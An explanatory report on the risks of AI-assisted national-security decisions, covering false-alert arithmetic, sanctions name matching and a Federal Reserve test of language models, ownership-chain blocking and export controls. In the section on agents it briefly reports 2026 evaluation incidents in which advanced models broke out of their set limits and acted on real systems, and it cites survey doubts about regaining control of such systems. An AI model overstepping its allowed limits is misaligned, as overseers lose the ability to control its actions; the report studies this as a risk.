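# Risks of AI-assisted national-security decisions in sanctions, export controls, intelligence and threat scoring

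## What these systems do and why most of their alerts are false

Governments use software to choose whom to examine and sometimes what to do about them, as do the banks, exporters and network operators that carry out their orders. A decision is AI-assisted if software scores, ranks, summarises or recommends, whether or not a person signs the result. Banks use such software to match customers against lists of people whose assets they must freeze, and export authorities use it to look for front companies behind orders for advanced chips. Intelligence agencies use it to choose whose communications to collect, border agencies to rate travellers, and grid operators to detect intruders.

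Any detector sometimes flags the wrong person. These errors are worse in national security because real threats are so rare that even a very good detector's alerts are usually false, and because acting on a false alert may do damage that can't be repaired later.

The evidence varies in strength. Some of it documents that an agency uses a system, some documents harm that resulted from one, and some argues that harm could occur. Older cases, in which the software followed hand-written rules or people made the mistake without software, show how errors arise but not how often current models make them.

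### From data to action

These systems all take in data, match or score it, and raise an alert if the result crosses a threshold. A person then reviews the alert, someone acts on it, and the outcome may feed into the next round of scoring.

Errors can start with the data. To score a person, an agency usually has to join records from several databases. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, describes how this can go badly wrong because identity numbers are often missing or incorrect, people marry and move, clerks swap first names and surnames, and a common name may belong to hundreds of people. Sanctions screening has the same problem because it depends on name matching. When software merges two people into one file, the resulting score mixes the conduct of both. Linked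 data also tend to be as inaccurate as the worst database in the set.

The software next checks the file against a list or gives it a threat score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person, firm or event is to be dangerous. Most techniques only rank cases from least to most interesting. People choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, and the National Research Council presumed that they would base it on the resources available for follow-up. Whether a case raises an alert may therefore depend as much on how many staff an office has as on what the suspect did.

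A reviewer then decides whether the case deserves more attention. This review is meant to stop mistakes, but the committee warned that an inexperienced reviewer can easily play safe by accepting the machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The action that follows may be slight, such as opening a file, or severe, and a case can move in steps from an alert to a frozen account. Moving to a harsher step is called procedural escalation.

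Feedback is the part agencies can most easily neglect. The committee wanted them to use reviewers' disagreements with the software to revise it, and to have experts check a sample of cases that had raised no alert. Without this feedback, the software repeats the same errors on the next batch of data.

### Rules, scores, summaries and agents

Four kinds of software can sit in the middle of this chain, and they fail differently.

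A fixed rule is a condition that an expert writes down. One of the National Research Council's examples is a group of people in regular contact who acquire toxins, guns or parts of explosives that their occupations do not require. A reviewer can read such a rule and see why it produced an alert, but the rule finds only what the expert thought of.

To build a machine-learned score, a developer supplies examples of dangerous and harmless cases, and the software finds the combination of features that best separates them. This works well for airport baggage, because many travellers pack forbidden items, often by accident, and an inspector can open the bag to check. There are few examples of terrorism to learn from. Software can look for anomalies instead, but ordinary people constantly do unusual things, such as visiting a new country, withdrawing a larger sum than before or telephoning a stranger.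 The more features the software considers together, the more people look unusual in some combination. The committee expected pattern searches to have minimal benefit when an agency has neither examples to learn from nor a known suspect to start from. It was far more hopeful about searches that begin with a known person and trace contacts, money and travel.

A language model writes a summary or a recommendation in prose. It may leave out a fact or invent one, and no threshold controls either mistake, so the reader has to check the underlying documents to catch it. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), respondents who discussed nuclear command distinguished sharply between deterministic, traceable models, which might earn trust, and generative ones, which several said could not. One wrote that with language models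 "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", which would use up much of the time saved.

Agents go further and carry out steps themselves, such as running queries, sending messages or blocking network traffic. A score that crosses the threshold can then trigger an action without a human reviewing it first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite several incidents made public in July and August 2026 in which advanced models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed arose in evaluations of their models. They show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not how often this happens in an agency's operational system.

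Public information about which AI systems intelligence agencies use is limited. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study commissioned by Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, lists ways the agencies could use AI, including translation, speaker identification and the triage of material from bulk collection. The researchers judged that attempts to predict individuals' behaviour would be of limited value for assessing threats. Their list covers possible uses and predates today's language models, and they omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with their partners.

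### Harm that outlasts the decision

Irreversible harm is harm that remains after the decision that caused it is withdrawn. Three questions help identify it: can anyone withdraw the act, how long does withdrawal take, and what damage remains afterwards? The answers below are rough and generic, and assume that each alert was false.

| Act | Can someone withdraw it? | How long does that take? | What damage remains? |
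|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen account | Yes, the bank or the authority can lift the block | Days after a simple mix-up of names, possibly years after a formal listing | Missed wages and rent, lost contracts, sometimes a failed business |
| Cancelled visa | Usually, by reinstatement or a new visa | Weeks or months, which may outlast a job offer or a university term | A lost post or course, time apart from family, a refusal on file |
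| Blackout | Yes, operators can restore supply | Hours or days, longer if equipment has failed | Spoiled goods, and deaths among people who rely on powered medical devices |
| Air strike | No | Never | Death, injury and destroyed homes |

The air strike fails every test. The frozen account is more instructive because the freeze can be completely reversed, but the harm may not be. The harm depends mostly on how long the freeze lasts. If a bank lifts it the same afternoon, the customer suffers some embarrassment. If it lasts over two paydays, it can put a small firm out of business, and releasing the money does not bring the firm back. An official who calls a measure "temporary" has therefore said only that it can be withdrawn, not that its harm can be undone.

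A government can withdraw a harmful security measure long before it repairs the harm, as an older case that did not involve AI shows. The National Research Council recalls that the United States interned citizens of Japanese origin in 1942. The government apologised in 1988 and began paying reparations to surviving internees in 1990.

Commercial fraud detection, where similar software works well, mostly avoids this problem. A bank that wrongly suspects a card payment can clear it up by calling the customer. The same committee concluded that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right based on a data-mining result alone.

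### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose that an agency screens N people. Let p be the base rate, the share of real threats among all the cases. Let d be the detection rate, the share of real threats that set off an alert, and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people who set one off. A false positive is an alert about someone or something that is not a threat. The screening produces N × p × d true alerts and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels, which leaves the formula that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for any search for rare events:

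precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the first term in the denominator almost vanishes and the false alerts take over.

epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, which a digital-rights group wrote about the screening of airline passenger records, puts numbers to this. Of 1,000,000 people, 100 are terrorists. The system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It therefore raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900). Precision is 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. Many people, when they hear "99% detection", conclude that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty. The true figure is nearly the reverse.

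The system in this example gives the right answer for 99% of the population. A vendor could honestly advertise it as 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

Catching all 100 terrorists would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate would raise it much more, to about 9% at a rate of 0.1% and about 50% at 0.01%. For half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

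The other way to raise precision is to screen fewer people. If the same 100 terrorists were among 10,000 people whom investigators already had some reason to examine, the same software would raise 99 true alerts and 99 false ones. This is why searches that start from a known suspect are preferred. Most alerts are false in mass screening for rare threats, but this need not be true for a short list drawn up on good evidence.

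An agency can also raise the threshold, but it may then miss real threats. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that counts how many suspicious attributes a person matches. Harmless people match a few by chance. As the required number rises, false alerts fall very fast, while detection stays high until the requirement passes the number of matches typical of a real target, and then falls too. In an invented example, harmless people match 2 attributes on average and real threats match 8, both counts vary randomly around those averages (a Poisson distribution), and there are still 100 threats in a population of 1,000,000.

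| Matches required for an alert | Real threats caught | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | about 52,600 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 55 | about 1,100 | 5% |
| 10 | 28 | about 46 | 38% |

None of the settings in the table works well. The strictest misses 72 of the 100 threats, and most of its alerts are still false. The example also overstates the software's performance because it treats attributes as independent. In practice, people from the same town or trade share many attributes, so a harmless person who matches one may well match five.

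### When a false alarm is worth raising

A system with low precision can still be useful. Whether an agency should act on a weak alert depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. This rule comes from medicine, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Let P be the probability that the threat is real, H the harm of acting wrongly and L the loss from failing to act against a real threat. Acting carries an expected harm of (1 − P) × H, because the harm arises only if the person is innocent. Holding back carries an expected loss of P × L. Acting is the better choice when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × H, and rearranging gives the bar:

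act only if P > H / (H + L)

Doctors do something like this by instinct. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows the same calculation to include money, distress and lost opportunities as well as medical harm.

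With H = 1 and L = 10, the bar is about 9%, and an alert from the passenger example, at just under 1%, falls well short. With L = 1,000, the bar drops to about 0.1% and the alert clears it. The alert just meets the bar when L is 101 times H, because there are 101 false alerts for each true one. An agency that believes a missed attack is a thousand times worse than a needless check is therefore rational to accept the example's 9,999 false alarms.

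H, however, depends on the action taken in response to the alert. It is very small when a clerk glances at a file, but an air strike on the wrong house does harm of the same order as the loss the strike was meant to prevent. The same alert can therefore justify the glance and fall far short of justifying the strike. If H equals L, the bar is 50%, and if H is ten times L, it is 91%.

A quick second check also adds information. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it. Applied to the 10,098 alerts, it would pass about 98 real threats and 100 harmless people, raising precision from 1% to just under 50%. A reviewer who reads the same faulty file is not independent, so actual gains will be smaller. When a quick check is possible, L should also be smaller, because it should count only the loss an agency would suffer by checking first. For most accounts it might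 freeze, that loss is whatever the owner could do with the money during the check. The argument for acting at once is therefore strongest when an opponent could do the damage before the check is finished, as an intruder already inside a control network might.

People can abuse the rule by choosing a high L. In the passenger example, setting L above 9,999 times H puts the threshold below the base rate, and the formula then recommends acting against all 1,000,000 people without any detector. Agencies have reasons to set L high, since the public will blame them for an attack they missed, while false alarms harm strangers. The National Research Council observed that policymakers face intense pressure to do something new after an attack, and it asked for a stricter test than "it's better than doing nothing". It also counted disproportionate responses to terrorism as themselves a threat to the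 country.

If each check takes an hour, 10,098 alerts would occupy five or six analysts for a year, to find 99 people. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* also describes alarm fatigue, in which staff who see one false alert after another may clear the true one. H for a closer look is small but never zero, and it grows with the number of alerts.

People who otherwise disagreed about counterterrorist data mining nearly agreed on what an alert should be allowed to lead to. Taipale (2007), who defended the technique before the US Senate, argued that it could help allocate scarce security resources but acknowledged that it could not provide security on its own. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a legal requirement that a pattern match lead only to further investigation. The National Research Council was much more sceptical but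 still thought pattern searches could help people decide where to send investigators. They disagreed mainly about whether those investigations would find terrorists, which is an empirical question.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

The evidence was thin in 2007. Harper (2007), a critic who gave written answers after the same Senate hearing, said that nobody had made the theoretical case for finding terrorists this way, which left only anecdotes. In the best-known one, US border officers turned away a Jordanian man in 2003, in part because of the Automated Targeting System, software that rates travellers. Officials cited what became of him eighteen months later as proof of the system's value. Even if the officials were right about him, one true alert is not enough to calculate the system's precision. That calculation also requires the number of other travellers the system flagged and how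 many of them were harmless.

Confirmed cases are the hardest data to get. The National Research Council knew of no data set that contained both terrorists and other people and labelled them correctly. An agency can estimate how many of its alerts are false by investigating a sample of the people it flagged, but missed threats are much harder to find. In the passenger example, one terrorist remains among the 989,902 people who were not flagged. An auditor who investigated 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding that person, and an audit that found nobody would give the same result as if the system had missed no one.

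Acting on an alert can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. If officers turn a traveller away, no one observes what the traveller would have done after entry. And if an agency classifies the outcomes it does observe, outside researchers have nothing to check its claims against.

Because developers lack data on outcomes, they train the software on records of suspicion: arrests, earlier investigations and analysts' opinions. The committee considered asking officers to label tens of thousands of files by hand, but recognized that software trained on those files would learn to imitate the officers, including their blind spots. If developers widened the definition of a person of interest to get more examples, the software would flag more innocent people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, cites Lum and Isaac's finding that predictive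 policing software trained on arrest data reproduced earlier over-policing. It also reports that when authorities watch some groups more closely than others, the best precision that any classifier can reach from the resulting data may fall.

Opponents also adapt to avoid detection. Someone who suspects that a bank reports large purchases can make many small ones instead. A test on last year's data cannot show how well the software will detect people who have since changed their habits, so the National Research Council wanted agencies to keep re-evaluating systems after deployment. It also wanted evaluators to be independent of the developers, because developers have an interest in a good result whether they are contractors or agency staff.

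Where tests exist, they often report a measure that doesn't show how many alerts are false. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* finds that major validation studies of tools for US pretrial hearings typically report the AUC, which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one. They rarely report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, at the threshold courts use. A tool with a high AUC can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Pretrial courts at least learn whom the police rearrest, while most security agencies learn less about the people they screen.

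### What practitioners use and fear

Because so few measurements are public, the views of insiders carry more weight. The most recent source for them is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published in September 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% served or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years. The institute recruited them through professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards people who already think AI is important. All were based in the United States, and only 16% named intelligence as a field of expertise, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy.

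Most respondents use AI tools at least several times a week, at work or privately. The published answers do not identify which agency systems they use or prove that any particular system is in service. When asked where AI could help national security most, 78% chose cybersecurity and defence, and 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning.

Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled cyber or biological weapons, ranked among the top three threats for 72% of respondents. On military use, 62% put among their top three concerns that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can control. A smaller group of 42, mostly specialists in defence or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, answered questions on nuclear systems, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. In this group, 62% ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, the same share chose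 automation bias under time pressure, and 52% chose limited transparency. The same problems occur in the decision chain.

Another group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% thought it depended entirely on how the system was built. In free-text answers, several respondents complained that the government cannot independently test the systems it buys and has to rely on vendors' claims. These answers are opinions about risk rather than records of harm, but those about testing describe the respondents' own institutions. The National Research Council's committee had asked agencies to close the same gap in testing eighteen years earlier.

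## How sanctions are imposed and screened for

Officials decide whom to put on a sanctions list, and banks then look for those people among their customers and payments. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) makes these decisions and runs more than 30 sanctions programs against terrorists, drug traffickers, weapons suppliers and foreign governments, among others. Designation means formally placing a person, firm, ship or aircraft on one of OFAC's lists.

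OFAC's staff research a designation, and lawyers review it before it takes effect. Banks check payments against OFAC's sanctions list, and the first check is usually automatic because a bank handles too many payments for its employees to read. Both OFAC and banks can make mistakes, but a mistake on the list affects every bank that uses it.

### From a target to a published name

The U.S. Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (25 March 2026) describes the computer systems of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and the work they support. A group within OFAC identifies a target under one of the sanctions programs, each of which has its own legal criteria. The group researches the grounds for designation, collects identifying details that the government can publish and puts together an evidence package. After a legal review, OFAC publishes many of the names on its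 Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). U.S. citizens, permanent residents and companies must then block any of the target's property that they hold, and they generally may not do business with the target.

The evidence comes from news reports, company filings, commercial databases, banks, police, intelligence agencies and foreign governments. Some of it is classified, but the published entry contains only unclassified identifying information, so a bank can know whom to screen for without knowing why they were listed.

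Joining records from so many sources can mix up two people. On Treasury's form, OFAC did not tick the box for controls that ensure all the information in a person's file "relates to the same individual". The controls it did describe check that entries are complete and in an acceptable form. They can reject an impossible date of birth but will accept a valid date that belongs to someone else. OFAC's analysts or lawyers may well catch such a mistake, but the assessment documents no technical control that would.

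OFAC does not claim an exemption from the Privacy Act's requirement to keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people they describe. But the Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and the Treasury acknowledges that the vast majority of the list data concerns foreign nationals.

The form also includes a question about whether the system uses AI, defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. OFAC ticked "none of the above"; any other answer would have required a separate AI assessment. OFAC also stated that it does not use these records for data mining. Nothing in the completed form suggests that AI chooses OFAC's targets, but the form covers an internal case system that holds only unclassified casework, so it gives little information about any tools that analysts use on classified material elsewhere.

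### From a published name to a blocked payment

OFAC publishes its lists in formats that software can read. Suppose it has listed a woman called Cindy Gonzales, and a bank has an unrelated customer called Cindi Gonzalez. When someone sends the customer $5,000, the bank's software compares her name with the list and raises an alert. An employee then has to decide whether the two women are the same person.

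If the bank employee decides that the customer is the person on the sanctions list, the bank blocks the money and reports it to OFAC. The report includes account numbers, payment details and information about the other parties, usually a name and some form of address. OFAC staff then review the transaction for anything unusual. A customer who was wrongly matched can apply for a licence to release the money, but she cannot ask OFAC to remove her from the list because she was never on it. The bank may meanwhile decide that keeping her as a customer is not worth the effort and close her account.

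None of this requires AI. The bank's software can score the two names by approximate string matching, or fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are.

The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one name into the other. "Cindi Gonzalez" becomes "Cindy Gonzales" with two changes, i to y and z to s. Each name has 14 characters, including the space, so the similarity is:

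1 − 2/14 = about 86%

The same innocent customer can trigger an alert at a bank that sets its threshold at 85% but not at one that sets it at 90%.

| Name on the list | Customer's name | Characters that differ | Similarity | Alert at 85%? | Alert at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cindy Gonzales | Cindi Gonzalez | 2 of 14 | 86% | Yes | No |
| Maria Silva | Mario Silva | 1 of 11 | 91% | Yes | Yes |
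| Li Wei | Li Wen | 1 of 6 | 83% | No | No |

These invented examples show two weaknesses of the measure. A single wrong letter lowers the score of a short name much more than that of a long one, so a clerk's typo could cause both banks to miss a listed Li Wei. And Maria and Mario, who are almost certainly different people, score higher than Cindi and Cindy, whose names sound the same.

Other methods correct some of these errors. Jaro-Winkler gives extra weight to matching letters at the start of a name. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Gonzalez Cindi" matches "Cindi Gonzalez" perfectly. Phonetic matching compares how names sound. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) notes that OFAC's public search tool combines edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic method, so it might give the two women a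 score other than 86%.

Users of OFAC's search tool set the match threshold with a slider. The tool applies fuzzy logic only to the name field. OFAC does not store the searches, which protects the privacy of the people being looked up but also prevents OFAC from using the search history to find out how often the tool returns the wrong person.

A customer with exactly the same name as a listed person scores 100%, so no threshold can separate the two. A reviewer has to compare something else, such as a date of birth or a passport number, which the list entry may not include. OFAC publishes the full Social Security numbers of listed Americans so that banks can tell them apart from people with similar names, but fewer than 1% of the targets on its lists have one.

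### How much better are language models?

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models could do this matching more accurately. Their staff paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's view, but neither of them was selling a product.

The researchers took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025. They paired each of these 689 entries with an identical copy, a random and obviously different entry, a variant that should match, and a similar entry that should not, which gave 2,756 comparisons for each system. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match "Havin Bank Limited" but not "Haven Banking Co." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the variants and the similar entries, and the researchers reviewed its output.

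The researchers then asked eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova), to score every pair from 0 to 100. They compared the scores with those of standard fuzzy-matching methods at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95.

The fuzzy methods gave high scores both to variants that should match and to lookalikes that should not. Raising their threshold removed false positives but lost many true matches. The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or 100, so the threshold made little difference. On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives than that method and found about as many true matches as the larger models.

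Some of the models' advantage came from tasks that don't require a language model. On the raw text, they found 40% more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After the researchers removed punctuation and standardised abbreviations such as "ltd" and "rd", the gain was about 17% over the average fuzzy method and 11% over the best one. Cleaning the text hardly changed the models' reduction in false positives. A bank that mainly wants to miss fewer sanctioned firms could therefore start by cleaning its data.

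These figures are hard to apply to a real bank. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but almost none of a bank's customers are on a sanctions list. Suppose a bank's fuzzy system raises 10,000 false alerts and 10 true ones, and the improvements carry over in full. The bank would have 800 false alerts and 11 true ones. Its employees would have far less to read, but only about 1.4% of the alerts would be true, up from 0.1%.

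The test also left out names of individuals, because many of those on OFAC's lists are transliterations that vary with how a name sounds. It therefore did not cover Cindi Gonzalez's case. The sample covered ten countries whose languages and alphabets the researchers felt able to check, such as France, Spain and Canada. OFAC's lists contain many names from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi, and the test did not measure how well the models would handle those.

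The test's labels are also debatable. It counts "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a different company from "Mellat Insurance Company". In a real payment, "Mellot" might be a different company, a typing error or a deliberate misspelling to evade sanctions. A model that confidently rules out the match scores well in the test but could let a prohibited payment through. Because the models' scores cluster at the extremes, a bank could not easily catch such a payment by lowering its threshold.

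Speed is the other obstacle. The larger models took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. A larger model would take 75 minutes to compare one customer with 10,000 listed names one after another, at 0.45 seconds each.

Allen and Hatfield therefore designed a cascade that uses the slow language model only for difficult cases. The system accepts a match if the two strings are identical or their fuzzy score is above 98, and rejects it if the score is below 45. The remaining pairs go to the language model. This reduced the average running time by 45% with almost no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved the remaining time.

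The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 from how scores related to outcomes in their study, so a bank with different data would have to set its own. The cascade also keeps some of the weaknesses of fuzzy matching. A listed firm whose name a clerk has spelled very differently may score below 45 and never reach the language model, and an innocent firm with the same name as a listed one would match automatically.

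### One wrong ownership link

Sanctions can also apply to a company because of who owns it. OFAC's list includes companies that designated people own or control, and the blocking requirement covers a target's interests in property as well as property held in the target's own name. A bank therefore needs to know who owns its corporate customers, which it cannot learn by comparing names.

Suppose that a bank applies a 50 percent ownership test. It treats a company as blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, and then treats that company as a blocked owner in turn. A commercial database wrongly attributes half of Company A to a sanctioned man because he has the same name as the real shareholder. The error then spreads:

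| Company | Who owns it | Blocked share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The wrongly identified man, 50% | 50% | Blocked |
| B | A, 60% | 60% | Blocked |
| C | B, 50% | 50% | Blocked |
| D | B, 50% | 50% | Blocked |
| E | C, 30%, and D, 25% | 55% | Blocked |

One mistaken identity blocks five companies, even if none of them is on any list. Even if the database were right about the man, his economic stake in Company E would be just over 8% (half of A's 16.5%). The test counts each blocked owner's whole holding as blocked, so it does not reduce his share at each step down the chain.

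Small errors near the limit can also change the result. If he held 49% of Company A, all five companies would be free to trade. A share sale that the database has not yet recorded could therefore leave all five wrongly blocked or wrongly cleared. After someone corrects the entry for Company A, a bank will release the other four only if it updates its data and runs the test again.

US banks have to follow OFAC's lists, but other authorities, including the United Nations, the European Union and the United Kingdom, publish their own, and the same person may appear on several lists with different spellings. A data supplier that combines the lists has to decide which entries refer to the same person. If it leaves duplicates, a customer with a similar name may trigger several alerts instead of one. If it merges two people by mistake, the combined entry has both people's aliases and birth dates,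 and will match more innocent customers than either entry did alone.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes the company's experiments with using language models to remove duplicate records. The company argues that people usually identify each other by details of their lives, such as where someone went to school, and that language models can use this context while older software could not. That is plausible, but a vendor's account of its own experiments is not evidence of how many mistakes the models make.

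### Why a bank blocks when in doubt

Banks have a strong incentive to avoid missing a match. As Allen and Hatfield explain, a missed match can lead to financial penalties and other enforcement action, while a false alarm requires a manual review and annoys the customer. The customer's loss from a delayed salary or a failed sale does not appear in the bank's accounts.

A bank that wants to minimize its expected loss will block a payment when P, the chance that an alert is a true match, exceeds H / (H + L). Here L is the bank's loss from letting a sanctioned payment through, and H is its loss from blocking an innocent customer. If L is 1,000 and H is 1, the bank will block when P is above about 0.1%. If the customer's loss is 50 and the bank had to count it, H would be 51 and the threshold would rise to nearly 5%. A bank that ignores the customer's loss will therefore block some people it would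 leave alone if it counted that loss.

A careful review would resolve many of these cases, but reviews cost money. A bank that expects a customer to trigger repeated alerts can avoid that expense by closing the account. Refusing business that the law allows is called over-compliance. OFAC collects reports of blocked property and rejected transactions, so its data may not include accounts that banks close as a precaution.

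This incentive can harm humanitarian trade. Exporters can apply to OFAC for a licence to send food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, but a licence does not oblige a bank to handle the payment. The payment still mentions Iran, may involve names that resemble listed ones, and probably earns the bank only a small fee. Charities that send money to countries under sanctions have the same problem. These are reasons to expect harm with or without AI, but they do not establish how many shipments or donations banks have turned away.

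Remittances often pass through money-services businesses, nonbank firms that transfer or exchange money. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports on suspicious transactions, has used what it calls "cutting edge technology" to single out more than 100 of these businesses along the border with Mexico. According to FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for the 2027 fiscal year, the operation led to six notices of investigation, dozens of referrals for examination and more than 50 compliance letters. These totals don't show how many of the businesses had broken a rule. FinCEN doesn't describe the technology as AI, and the operation targeted money laundering rather than sanctions violations. Still, learning of such an operation gives a bank another reason to avoid the whole sector.

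Political pressure adds to the incentive. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the administration would use sanctions "explicitly and aggressively for immediate maximum impact". Under a presidential memorandum calling for maximum pressure on Iran, Bessent also started a series of meetings at which FinCEN exchanges information with law enforcement and financial institutions.

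US measures can also reach financial firms abroad. In 2025, FinCEN cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, from the US financial system. It accused the group of laundering billions of dollars for North Korean hackers and for criminal networks that ran cryptocurrency scams. For a bank that depends on dollar payments, losing that access would cost far more than losing any single customer. In the formula, L becomes very large and the threshold for blocking falls close to zero.

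### Where the Treasury uses AI

Reports that banks file become evidence for later investigations. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received nearly 29 million filings under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. That is about 79,000 a day, far too many for its roughly 260 staff to read. FinCEN passes information from the filings to OFAC, which uses it to find people who evade sanctions and to support new designations.

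Among the Treasury's plans for AI, FinCEN's are the most closely related to sanctions. FinCEN planned to release FinChat, a tool to answer its staff's questions about filings and other data, between April and June 2026. It planned to introduce a second tool between July and September that would let users outside FinCEN search the written accounts in suspicious activity reports by meaning, so that a query could find a relevant report even if its wording differed. FinCEN also asked Congress for another $6 million and four staff to expand its use of AI and advanced analytics. The release dates are targets in a budget request, which doesn't confirm that either tool is in service.

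A search tool affects which reports an investigator reads, although it does not designate anyone. A mistaken match with a listed person could therefore end up as evidence about that person. Suppose a bank wrongly matches Cindi Gonzalez with the listed woman and reports her. If a search later returns this report in an investigation of the listed woman, Gonzalez's address could end up in the listed woman's file, and the bank's mistake would look like independent evidence. No public record shows that this has happened. An investigator could prevent it by checking whether the report contained anything beyond the original name match.

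In FinCEN's survey for the 2024 fiscal year, 89% of law enforcement and regulatory users said that data they had searched led to the detection and deterrence of illegal activity, and 74% were satisfied with the search system. The survey doesn't measure how many of the people named in the filings had done nothing wrong.

The rest of the Treasury says less about AI and sanctions. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Malik (2025), the department's chief AI officer, writes that AI models help it detect money laundering and sanctions evasion. He includes this in a list that mixes current and planned uses, and he does not name the office responsible, so the strategy does not show whether such a model is already running or whether its results ever enter an OFAC evidence package.

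The Treasury's public inventory of AI uses, released in January 2026, is mostly informative about taxes. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the tax agency accounts for nearly half of the entries. The *Treasury Compliance Plan* leaves each bureau and office to identify its own uses and assess their risks. In its review *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, welcomed the inventory but asked the Treasury to explain how it decides which uses to publish and which remain classified, and what makes a use "high-impact". Until the Treasury answers, a missing entry could mean either that an office uses no AI or that it has chosen not to disclose its use.

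A separate law requires agencies that use data mining to assess how well it works and report the results to Congress. U.S. Treasury's *2025 Consolidated Privacy and Civil Liberties Reports* include such reports from FinCEN, the IRS and the bureau that taxes alcohol and tobacco, but none from OFAC. This is consistent with OFAC's statement that it does not mine its data. The public therefore gets no measure of the accuracy of sanctions screening under this law, and private banks do most of that screening anyway.

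New rules for stablecoin issuers, a small part of the industry, may produce some of the missing evidence. OFAC and FinCEN are preparing regulations that will require these companies, whose digital tokens are designed to hold a steady value, to keep records of how they test and audit their sanctions controls. OFAC will be able to ask for the results. The U.S. Treasury plans to store them in OFAC's internal case system, and the privacy assessment makes no provision for publishing them.

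## How export controls are applied and tightened

Export controls limit what companies may sell abroad, to whom and for what use. A bank screening a payment for sanctions mainly needs to know who the parties are, but an exporter also has to work out what its product can do and where it will end up. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and can fine an exporter that makes a mistake.

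The bureau's public documents describe a process run by people, with little sign of AI. But its newer rules depend on who owns a company or who rents computing power from it, and large exporters can hardly check this without software.

### From a product to a licence

The exporter first classifies the item by comparing its technical features with the Commerce Control List, which groups controlled items under codes. Advanced AI chips, for instance, come under code 3A090. The code and the destination determine whether a sale normally needs a licence. Many ordinary products are not on the list and need a licence only for certain destinations, buyers or uses.

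People make expensive mistakes at this stage even without software. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of some partly US-made chipmaking equipment to South Korea after the US government restricted one of its customers. The company's compliance staff then used a test from import law to decide that the equipment was foreign-made. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this was the wrong test, and the company agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions.

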